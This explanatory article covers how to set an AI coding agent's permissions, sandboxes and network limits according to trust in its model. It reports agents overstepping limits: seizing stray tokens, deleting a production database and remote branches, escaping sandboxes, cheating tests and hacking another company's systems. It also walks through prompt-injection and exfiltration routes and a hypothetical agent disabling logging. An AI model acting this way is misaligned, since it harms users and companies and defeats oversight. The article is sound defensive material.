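# Scaling an AI agent's tool permissions to how much its underlying model is trusted

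## What it means to base an agent's permissions on trust in its model

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it call tools and act on the results. Programmers use agents to edit code and run commands, and other people use them to read mail, search databases and send requests under real credentials. In many of these products, the model can be replaced. Suppose a company connects a coding assistant to its account on GitHub, where it stores its source code, and can run the assistant on either of two models. One seldom misreads an instruction, while the other costs a tenth as much but misreads instructions more often. The tools, the users and the GitHub credential stay the same whichever model the company picks. The company has to decide whether the assistant should also get the same access with either model.

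For fifty years, security engineers have held that access should depend on the job rather than on who does it. This principle settles less about agents' permissions than one would hope because of how they work.

### Model, harness and tool call

A language model only produces text, so it cannot delete a file on its own. Its text has effects through the harness, the software around the model that passes it information, runs its tool calls and applies rules to them. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), from the company that makes the Claude models, lists the parts of a harness as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also distinguishes the harness from the environment, the world in which the task takes place.

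The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool. To call a tool, the model outputs a short structured text that names the tool and fills in its arguments, such as a request to list the open issues in one repository (a project's store of code). The harness reads that text, checks it against any rules it has, runs the call with whatever credential it holds, and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model's output contains no tool call.

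The model never holds a permission in the ordinary sense. It proposes actions, and something else must decide whether they go ahead. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) is a survey built on this point. A line in the prompt asking the model to stay away from the production database is only a request. Basing permissions on trust in the model means setting the rules outside the model according to what one knows about it.

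### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They proposed it mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it applies to honest programs as well as malicious ones. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduced the page that states it for a university course on computer security.

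Applied strictly, the principle gives both versions of the coding assistant the same permissions. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) describe almost exactly this case in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. An assistant that has to summarize the open issues of one repository needs two read-only tools, whatever model it runs on. It usually gets more. If the user logs in with GitHub's older kind of access token and its general repository setting, the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can reach.

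That surplus is an example of ambient authority, which is access a program gets automatically because of who is running it, regardless of what it is doing. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) define it as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. Their analogy is a world of doors without keys, where a door opens for anyone it deems worthy. On a Unix computer, a program asks to open a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. An agent that runs commands on a developer's laptop can therefore open nearly everything the developer can, including files unrelated to the task.

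*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a classic example of how this goes wrong, from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler collected statistics about how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a license to write files in that directory, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file entered it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a license to write in SYSX, and the billing information was lost.

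Hardy points out that the code for the debugging output was correct until the staff added the license. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, but no way to specify which one to use for a particular write. The staff first added a system call for switching between the two, then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability token, an unforgeable object that grants its holder one specific permission. A program uses the same token to identify a file and prove its right to access it.

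This problem arises easily with agents. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes that request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment, even though each component checked what it could.

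Being better at compiling would not have helped Hardy's compiler detect that the billing file was off limits. A language model that reads the invoice message, however, may well identify it as a stranger's email with no authority to order a payment. This difference matters for the two-model question because the quality of the model affects how often the deputy gets confused, though it does not reduce the surplus authority that makes the confusion harmful.

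### Why an agent's needs are hard to know in advance

If the company removed the agent's surplus permissions, the choice of model might matter much less, but it is harder to identify which permissions are surplus for an agent than for ordinary software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with apps on Android phones. An app does a fixed set of things, its developer declares the permissions it needs, and an analyst can read the code to check whether it really needs them. An agent has no such code. It works out its steps as it goes, from a request in plain language, and the next request may call for quite different steps.

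In one example, a user asks a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service similar to GitHub, saying that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and gives it no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, and the old policy no longer fits. The system can wipe the agent's context and derive a new policy, which is safe but loses what the agent has learned, or it can revise the policy while the context still contains text from strangers, which may influence the revision.

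*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents make the problem easier. It argues that companies gave people permissions by role because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task, whereas an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, from which software can compute a permission set on the spot. The argument has some merit, but this method works only about as well as the text specifies what the agent needs. "Comment on issue 745" nearly states its own permissions, but an agent told to "fix the failing build" has to find out which files need changing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly calls for a scope that fits the current task and changes with it, which is a reasonable goal but leaves open how to reach it.

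Reviewing permissions one at a time can also miss risks that arise from their combination. For example, an agent without access to some sensitive data may still be able to approve another agent's access to it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) uses such cases to argue that a chain of permissions can be dangerous even when each one looks harmless.

In practice, an agent often has more permissions than its task needs, and whether it uses the extra ones depends partly on the model. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have done the job. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases, and the other five did so less often. This failing is known as over-privileged tool selection.

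Trust in the model matters even when an agent's permissions are perfectly scoped, because some jobs, such as repairing a production database, require dangerous access even at a minimum. Least privilege limits the agent to the permissions the job requires, but the company must still decide whether this agent, running on this model, should do the job at all.

### Four causes, and four kinds of trust

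Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post about a feature in which a second model checks a coding agent's actions before they run, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, each of which calls for a different kind of trust in the model.

An overeager action is a step taken to help the user that goes beyond what the user authorized. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The agent understood the goal but lacked restraint. Trust here means confidence in the model's restraint, which greater ability doesn't guarantee and, if anything, makes more important because a more capable model is better at finding such tokens.

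In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy or a colleague's branch of the code for its own. Trust here means trust in the model's accuracy, which is probably what most people have in mind when they call one model more reliable than another.

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent reads in order to redirect it. A file might tell the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". One needs to trust the model to resist such instructions, but a single figure for its resistance can mislead, because the same model can look very safe or moderately unsafe depending on how persistent the attacker is. Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt in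 one benchmark, and around 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times.

The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the March post that it did not currently see this in practice, and its log contains no case of it. A hypothetical example is an agent that switches off logging so that nobody will notice what it does next. Trusting a model would then mean being confident that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A good test record is weaker evidence against misalignment than against honest mistakes, because a model that is hiding its goal has a reason to do well on tests.

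These kinds of trust need not rise together. According to Anthropic's containment post, less capable models are more likely to misread a situation and make obvious errors. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often bypassing restrictions nobody thought to write down. The post reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach) to complete a task, and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The company with two models may find that the expensive one deserves more trust for its accuracy but less for its restraint.

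Anthropic concludes more simply that the defense in all four cases is to block the action. That is right for an action about to run. It helps less with deciding beforehand how much access to give an agent, because that decision depends on predicting what the agent will do, and the evidence for that prediction differs from cause to cause.

### Chance times damage

The usual way to put the forecast to work is to define risk as a product:

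risk = chance of a harmful action × damage the action could do

Anthropic describes the risk of its own deployments in terms of these two components. Model quality mainly affects the first. Permissions cap the second, whichever of the four causes is at work. For example, nobody can steal a credential from the sandbox if it never enters the sandbox.

As an invented example, suppose the expensive model takes a destructive wrong step in one task out of 10,000, and the cheap model in one out of 1,000. The worst such step takes 2,000 hours to repair under the broad GitHub token, and 20 hours under a token limited to one repository. With the broad token, the expected loss per task is at most 0.2 hours for the expensive model and 2 hours for the cheap one. With the narrow token, the cheap model's expected loss is at most 0.02 hours, a tenth of the limit for the expensive model with the broad token.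 Other numbers could change the ranking, but the right comparison is between combinations of model and token, which a company can't make by looking only at the models.

The formula is crude because it gives an average, which means little when the company could not survive or undo the loss. The chance of a loss is also not a fixed property of the model, as the injection figures show. And ability affects both the chance and the size of a loss, since a more able model can do more harm with the same access. For example, Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Yet in April 2026 it held back a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with its access, to be too high. An organization with many models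 might sort them into trust tiers, named levels that each fix a set of permissions, but tiers based on ability alone would miss the greater harm a more able model can do.

### Trust in the user, the task and the tool

Much of what goes wrong with agents has little to do with the model. Anthropic describes a controlled exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee by email into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. The agent completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs.

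Anthropic explains that its model-level defenses rely on the user's intent, and here the user gave the instruction. It adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. That seems a little generous, since a careful contractor might ask why a setup script has to mail out passwords. Still, most buyers want a model that follows its user faithfully, and that faithfulness doesn't protect a user who has been deceived. According to Anthropic, the defenses that would have worked are a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach and egress control, which limits where and in what form data may leave a sandbox.

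Tasks also differ in how much is at stake and how clearly people state them. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent issued a command to delete the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. This can be classed as overeager action, but much of the fault lies in the request. A better model might have asked what the user meant, but a clearer request would have made the question unnecessary.

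Trusting a tool means trusting both its code and the content it returns. A GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still load a project's README that contains malicious instructions into the model's context. Where the tool runs also matters. The company can inspect a tool installed on its own machines and pin the version so that it doesn't change after the review. The operator of a remote tool can change it at any time after the company approves it. If that happens, the approval covers software that nobody at the company has examined, whichever model is making the calls.

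## Listing what the agent can reach and what damage it could do

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers depend on. PocketOS makes software for rental businesses, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and that the outage lasted 30 hours. According to Railway, which hosted the database, the agent found an access token in a file on the user's machine, and the token gave access to everything in the account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

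A list of the agent's tools would not have included that token. The first step in setting permissions is therefore to list everything the agent can reach, including things nobody meant it to use.

### A coding agent at a software company

For example, a software company might use a coding agent to fix bugs that customers report. The agent runs on a developer's laptop, under the developer's account. It has four tools, which read files, edit files, run shell commands and connect to GitHub, where the agent can push changes to any branch of the company's repository.

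The laptop has a test database with made-up records. The production database, with the customers' records, runs in the cloud. Customers install the company's code libraries from a package registry, and the developer's home directory holds a token for publishing to it. The same directory holds cloud credentials that can create and delete servers and databases. A separate deployment agent watches the repository's main branch and deploys any change there to production.

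### Making the list

The procedure is short, though the third step can take a while:

1. List the tools, with everything each one could do if the model chose the worst possible arguments.
2. List the data the agent can read, and mark whatever strangers can write to, such as bug reports.
3. Search the agent's environment for credentials, and look up what each one opens with the service that issued it.
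4. List the network addresses the agent can connect to.
5. List the other agents it can call, and those that read what it writes.
6. For each entry, write down the worst result, who would suffer from it and whether the company could undo it.

Counting the shell as just one of the four tools understates what the agent can reach. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces one harness's description of its shell tool, which gives the side effects as "anything the command does", including network calls and package installs. Commands also inherit the credentials in their environment, so a prompt injection can steal them without exploiting any software vulnerability, as *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) points out. Credentials stored in files are exposed too. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that scripts running on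 the user's own machine can usually open the standard file of cloud credentials. In the example, the shell alone therefore gives the agent access to the production database, although the database doesn't appear in the list of four tools.

Many users have granted this much access, perhaps without noticing. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of active command-line users had a standing rule in June 2026 that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives nearly the same access because a Python program can run shell commands.

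Hiding a tool from the model doesn't remove the access behind it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) distinguishes the authority a harness shows to the model from the authority that remains available in the running system, and the inventory has to cover both.

It is easy to misjudge what a credential allows from its name. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and Abdelwahab concedes that the setup screens didn't make it obvious which to choose. The PocketOS token was the broadest kind. Agents make this error too. Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control.

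Some permissions on the list can be removed right away. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that an agent given a job like fixing a failing test should not get write access to the pipeline that builds and releases the software. For less obvious cases, *Aletheia* (2026) suggests running the task with all the requested permissions, then removing one and running it again. If the agent still finishes, the task probably didn't need that permission. But one successful run is weak evidence, since an unused permission may cover a rare recovery path, as Silverlock warns in *The Agent Access Model*.

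The list also goes out of date because tools change after approval. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends blocking any action an update adds to a connector until the connector's owner has reviewed it.

### Five levels at which to limit access

An entry on the list need not be all or nothing. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a company can set privilege. Suppose the company adds a tool for querying the production database, so that the agent can investigate a bug in the ordering system:

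| Level | What the company decides | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model sees | Whether the query tool appears at all |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | Available while investigating, gone while editing code |
| Argument | What the call may act on | Only the orders table, and only to read it |
| Data returned | How much reaches the model | Order numbers without customers' names |
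| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A helper that writes tests gets no query tool |

Surapani and colleagues consider it weak to restrict only the inventory of tools, because every tool that remains keeps its full power. Restricting a tool's arguments often does more, since a tool that can only read one table cannot delete anything. But a limit on one tool holds only if no other tool can get around it. The restriction to the orders table does not protect the database while the shell can open it with the developer's cloud credentials.

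### A scale for damage

In a study of coding sessions under different approval methods, Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10. A 0 is a fully reversible action inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is damage to production, such as deleting rows from a production database. A 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

Anthropic gives only these three reference points, so a company has to fill in the rest. One workable scale assigns 1 to 3 to damage that affects only the person running the agent, 4 to 6 to damage that reaches colleagues or a single customer, and 7 to 9 to damage that affects production or customers generally. Within each band, irreversible damage gets the higher number.

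*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes a different scale, with seven levels based on whether an action is reversible, whether it reaches another party and whether it grants someone access. This makes scoring more consistent but ignores the size of the harm, so sharing one trivial file with an outsider ranks above permanently deleting everything the user owns. Access is still worth considering, because a credential does no harm until it is used. A credential should therefore get the same score as the most harmful thing it gives access to.

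The highest single score is a better guide to the damage an agent could do than the sum of its scores. *Recursive Governance* (2026), for example, weights a read-only internal tool at 0.5 and an irreversible one, such as a wire transfer, at 5. In a simple sum, an agent with twelve read-only tools would score 6 and rank above an agent with only the wire-transfer tool. The scores also don't belong in the formula that multiplies chance by damage, because a 10 is not twice as bad as a 5. That formula needs a real quantity, such as money or hours of repair.

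### Whether the company can undo it

People tend to overestimate how much of an agent's damage can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring things exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A leak always fails the third requirement, however good the backups are.

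PocketOS needed outside help to undo the damage. Abdelwahab reports that the company has all its data back, but Railway recovered the database. The backups alone did not protect the data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports the founder's complaint that they were on the same volume as the live data. Deleting a volume from Railway's dashboard left 48 hours to undo the deletion, while deleting it through the API took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour window for both.

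Restoring a backup can do damage of its own. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with text files, putting back the saved version erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's.

Many tools come with labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", which could be copied into the inventory to save work. When Waghmare and Sufi compared such labels with their own ratings of how reversible each tool's effects are, the two differed for 118 of 481 tools. The labels weren't necessarily wrong in those cases, because the ratings are also open to dispute. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help and agreed with only 75. Reasonable people will disagree about these entries, which is a reason to record the reasoning behind each one.

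The table below is the company's inventory before it adds any controls. The first score applies if the laptop can reach only the company's own services, and the second applies if it can reach any address on the internet.

| What the agent can reach | Worst result | Who suffers | Can the company undo it? | Score | Score with open internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Overwrites colleagues' branches | Developers | Usually, from someone's copy | 4 | 10 |
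| Test database | Deletes the made-up records | The developer | Yes, by reloading them | 1 | 1 |
| Production database | Deletes customers' records | Customers | Mostly, from last night's backup | 8 | 10 |
| Package registry | Publishes a harmful version | Customers who install it | No, it may already have run | 9 | 9 |
| Cloud credentials | Deletes servers, databases and backups | The whole company | No | 10 | 10 |
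| Deployment agent, through the main branch | Releases code that exposes customers' records | Customers | No | 10 | 10 |

### Permissions that are dangerous together

The repository's score rises from 4 to 10 because an agent with an internet connection can leak what it reads. Willison (2025) describes the general pattern in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. If an agent can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can communicate with the outside, an attacker can use prompt injection to steal that data.

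This kind of theft requires an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. Without private data, there is nothing to steal. If the agent reads only trusted text, it never sees the attacker's instructions, and if it can't send data out, the attacker never receives what it finds. A single tool can provide all three capabilities. Willison cites GitHub's official connector for agents, which could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, open private repositories and publish what it found in a pull request.

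The coding agent has all three risky capabilities once its laptop can reach the internet: it reads bug reports written by customers, it has access to private source code, and it can use the shell to send data anywhere. Silverlock adds that an agent can read a table and post it to an outside address before a monitoring system designed for human speed has finished sampling the traffic.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, or it can change things or communicate externally. In Meta's example, everything an internal coding agent reads is filtered by author, so that it gets no untrusted input. That wouldn't work well for the software company, because its agent's job is to read customers' reports. The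 company could more easily restrict which addresses the laptop can connect to, although data can still leak through the permitted ones.

An agent can leak information through any outbound channel left open, so the list needs to include all of them. Owiredu-Ashley tested a defense that removed an office agent's email tool, and the attack success rate measured by the benchmark fell from 40% to zero. But in one run, the agent invited the attacker's address to a calendar event and put the information in the invitation. The benchmark checked only for email, so it counted the attack as a failure.

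Meta states that the Rule of Two doesn't cover an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. Abdelwahab's account of the PocketOS deletion involves no attacker. The agent could reach a sensitive system and change it, a combination the rule would have allowed.

### When the permissions belong to several agents

Even if the company deleted the cloud credentials from the laptop, the coding agent could still reach production through the deployment agent, a route that neither agent's own list of permissions shows. The coding agent writes to the main branch, the deployment agent releases what it finds there, and the released code runs next to the customers' records.

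*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* gives a method for finding such routes. It draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Exchanging messages creates arrows in both directions, because a reply can also carry instructions. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do itself plus everything the agents along its arrows can do.

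In a large organization nearly every agent would soon connect to every other, so the method keeps only arrows that span enough of the company. It places all resources in a tree of divisions and departments and calculates a distance between any two:

distance = sensitivity × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0, and sensitivity runs from 1 to 2. In the paper's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to a division at depth 1. With a sensitivity of 1.75, the distance between a resource in Finance and one in Engineering is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Two resources in different parts of Finance are about 0.05 apart. The example keeps only arrows between agents whose permissions span at least 0.22, which leaves out most traffic inside a department.

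This distance doesn't measure severity. Reading the production database and deleting it are zero apart because both act on the same resource. The method also assumes that an agent can bring about anything the agents along its arrows could do, which overstates its power in most cases. The method is better for finding connections than for scoring them, which the 0 to 10 scale can do.

The paper's most practical condition is that someone must explicitly authorize every arrow. The paper also forbids certain pairings outright, such as an agent with an approver it can influence. If the software company had a third agent approve releases by reading the coding agent's test reports, that pairing would break the rule even if both agents behaved well in every test.

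A small company can draw the arrows by hand, and the important one here runs from the coding agent to the deployment agent. OpenAI suggests asking for an agent's maximum completed effect, which is the most serious thing it can bring about before an independent person or system has to decide. For the coding agent, that is currently a release to every customer. If the repository required a developer's approval for changes to the main branch, the most the coding agent could complete by this route would be a bad proposal.

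## Isolating the agent's process, files and network

Most of the high scores in the software company's inventory come from the coding agent's ambient authority on the developer's laptop. Running the agent somewhere the cloud credentials don't exist protects them more reliably than telling the model to leave them alone, because models are unevenly cautious. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which agents were more likely to refuse risky system operations than code with subtle bugs.

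Microsoft's *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) adds that the controls must sit outside anything the agent can inspect or influence, since a control within its reach is "just one tool call away from being bypassed". The advice is based on a year of running an agent that operates cloud services.

### What the Linux kernel can refuse

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, by making a system call. Linux has about 400 system calls. Kerrisk (2023) points out in *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface* that each one is a possible way to attack the kernel, and that most programs need only a few.

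Seccomp lets a program install a filter that the kernel runs at every system call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments and returns an action, such as allowing the call, returning an error or killing the process. Child processes inherit the filter, and if several filters apply, the kernel takes the strictest action they return.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox". To open a file, a program passes the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't read the name stored there. It can block opening files altogether, but it can't allow access to the project's source code while blocking access to the cloud credentials. The restriction exists because another part of the program could otherwise change the name after the filter checked it but before the file was opened.

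Landlock, another Linux feature, can apply different rules to different files. Salaün (2026) says in *Landlock* that its goal is to restrict "ambient rights", which are much the same as ambient authority. A program can use it to limit itself to reading one directory and writing in another, and can later add limits but never remove them. Network rules are less precise because they work by port number. A rule can allow connections to port 443, which nearly every website uses, but it can't allow GitHub while blocking an attacker's server on the same port.

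Landlock's protection also depends on the kernel's version. For example, the first two versions of Landlock couldn't stop a program from emptying a file. Salaün recommends that programs apply whatever limits the running kernel supports. That makes sense for software that runs on machines its developers don't control, but the same agent may run under weaker limits on an older kernel.

### Process sandboxes

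Few companies write such rules by hand. Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS provide ready-made ways to isolate a program. Bubblewrap uses namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of the files, processes and network, so the agent can't open a file outside its view. Seatbelt checks each operation against a profile.

Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox, but the user has to turn it on. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command can write only to the project's directory and a temporary one, and the list of approved network addresses starts out empty. By default, the command can still read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials, so the user has to list the files to block.

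The sandbox covers shell commands, but the agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it and follow separate permission rules. If a developer blocks the credentials file in the sandbox settings but not in those rules, shell commands can't read the file, while the agent's file-reading tool still can.

The agent can also leave this kind of sandbox without exploiting a flaw. If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. When a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, usually subject to approval. Developers can exempt commands that don't work in the sandbox, such as Docker's, and these run with the developer's full access. If an exempt command acts on a file in the project, the agent can edit that file first. Anthropic provides one setting that stops Claude Code from starting without a sandbox and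 another that prevents retries outside it. A company that relies on the sandbox should use both.

### Containers and gVisor

A container gives the agent a complete environment of its own. If the whole agent runs inside one, its file tools and connectors are isolated too. But a container still shares the host's kernel, as Sekaran and Selajev explain in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*. The agent can escape through a flaw in that kernel, or if the container has more privileges than it needs.

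gVisor, which Google created, reduces how much of the shared kernel the agent can reach. gVisor's introduction for security researchers calls it an "application kernel", as distinct from a virtual machine or a system-call filter. A component named the Sentry intercepts the agent's system calls and carries them out itself. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that the Sentry has only a restricted set of real system calls at its disposal. Seccomp and namespaces confine the Sentry in turn, so, as gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* describes it, the agent faces two layers.

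gVisor's main drawback is speed. Northflank's *What is gVisor* says that gVisor slows work that uses files or the network heavily, but has much less effect on work that mostly uses the processor. Building software tends to involve a lot of files, so the slowdown would probably be noticeable for a coding agent. Northflank, which sells hosting, also recommends microVMs over gVisor where customers may be hostile to one another. Anthropic uses gVisor in roughly that situation, for claude.ai, and calls it dependable.

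### Virtual machines

A virtual machine (VM) runs its own kernel on simulated hardware provided by a program called the hypervisor. An agent that takes complete control of that kernel is still inside the VM. To escape, it must also compromise the hypervisor or one of the simulated devices.

A microVM, such as Amazon's Firecracker, omits most of those devices, so it starts faster and leaves less to attack. Docker markets microVMs to users of coding agents and gives each microVM a private copy of Docker, because Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's process sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* calls a dedicated VM the strongest separation and rates the setup effort as high.

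| Method | What must fail for the agent to get out | Start-up and upkeep | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp | The kernel's handling of a permitted call | Immediate; someone must revise the list of calls as software changes | Any program that needs a blocked call |
| Landlock | The kernel, or a rule that is too broad | Immediate; protection varies with the kernel | Files and ports outside the rules |
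| Process sandbox | The kernel, or an exemption | Nearly immediate; exemptions pile up | Docker, most database clients, some command-line tools |
| Container | The host's kernel, or the configuration | Short; someone must update the image | The developer's own tools and files, unless shared |
| gVisor | The Sentry, then the Linux limits around it | Milliseconds, by the project's account; updates to gVisor | Speed in file and network work |
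| MicroVM | The hypervisor or one of its few devices | Short boot; a second kernel to patch | Direct use of the host's programs and hardware |
| Full VM | The hypervisor or one of its many devices | Full boot; a second operating system to patch | The same, and more memory |

Sandbox software needs maintenance because old flaws are the easiest to exploit. InfoQ's *Google Donates Agent Substrate and gVisor to the CNCF* (2026) reports that Google is donating the gVisor sandbox to a foundation that no single vendor controls, so its maintenance should depend less on one company's plans.

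### How isolation holds against current models

The barriers in the table look weaker than they did a year or two ago. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that advanced models reliably escape badly configured containers. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, found that Claude Mythos Preview saturates their public benchmark. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security firm Trail of Bits as saying that an ordinary VM no longer contains an agent skilled at hacking. Containment has also failed outside a benchmark. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems while trying to cheat on a security test.

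Anthropic's experience with its own products is more reassuring. It writes that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable, and that the failures came from software it had built around them. This is compatible with the earlier evidence, because an agent working on a hacking test has a reason to attack its hypervisor, while an agent fixing bugs rarely does. Similarly, Kingscote (2026) thinks in *Sandboxing and AI* that off-the-shelf sandboxes may be enough for coding agents on a laptop, but that security testing needs several layers and constant monitoring.

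For a company choosing between two models, the more able one may therefore need the stronger barrier.

### Sharing files with the agent

An agent in a container or VM needs some files from outside. Mounting a folder makes it available inside, but each mounted folder is a deliberate exception to the isolation. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Read-only suits reference material the agent doesn't need to change. The no-delete mode guards against a mistaken cleanup, but the agent can still erase a file's contents by overwriting it, so the user needs a backup with either writable mode.

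Path checks have a well-known weakness with symbolic links, or symlinks, which are files that redirect to another location. Suppose the agent may use the folder `project`, which contains a link named `notes` pointing to the developer's credentials. A harness that checks only the path `project/notes` approves it because it is inside the permitted folder. The operating system then follows the link and opens the credentials. To prevent this, the harness has to follow the link and check where it leads before approving access. Anthropic mentions this problem as a pitfall in building Cowork.

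An agent can also cause harm outside the sandbox through a folder it is allowed to write to, even when the sandbox works as designed. If the agent changes the project's test script and the developer then runs the tests in an ordinary terminal, the changed script runs with the developer's full access. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to some files that would run this way, such as shell start-up files and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. It can't block writes to the source code, because editing that code is the agent's job, so someone has to review the changes before running them outside the sandbox.

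### Limiting the network

File limits and network limits reinforce each other. As Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains, an agent with open network access could send out any secret it managed to read. An agent with unrestricted file access could alter something on the machine to gain network access.

In July 2026 AISI found that some agents in a security evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they didn't have to break through a network barrier.

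Most controls on an agent's outbound traffic rely on a proxy, a program that relays connections and can refuse them. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, a command has no network connection of its own. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks each requested host name against a list of approved ones. Programs that can't use a proxy, including most database clients, fail even when their server is on the list.

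By default this proxy reads the host name but not the encrypted contents. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach hosts that aren't on the list. A company that needs more certainty can run a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but it then has more software to maintain and a new place where secrets appear unencrypted.

The agent may also have tools that don't use the proxy. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's web search and web fetching bypass its egress controls, and recommends turning search off unless someone needs it. Anyone who restricts an agent to a list of approved addresses should therefore check which tools the list covers.

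### Keeping credentials outside

An agent often needs to use a credential but doesn't need to hold it. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the sandbox contains only a limited credential for a proxy that handles Git, the program that records and shares changes to code. The agent asks this proxy to push its work. The proxy checks the credential and the destination, including whether the push goes to the branch configured for the session. If the checks pass, it attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request. An attacker who took over the whole sandbox still wouldn't have the token.

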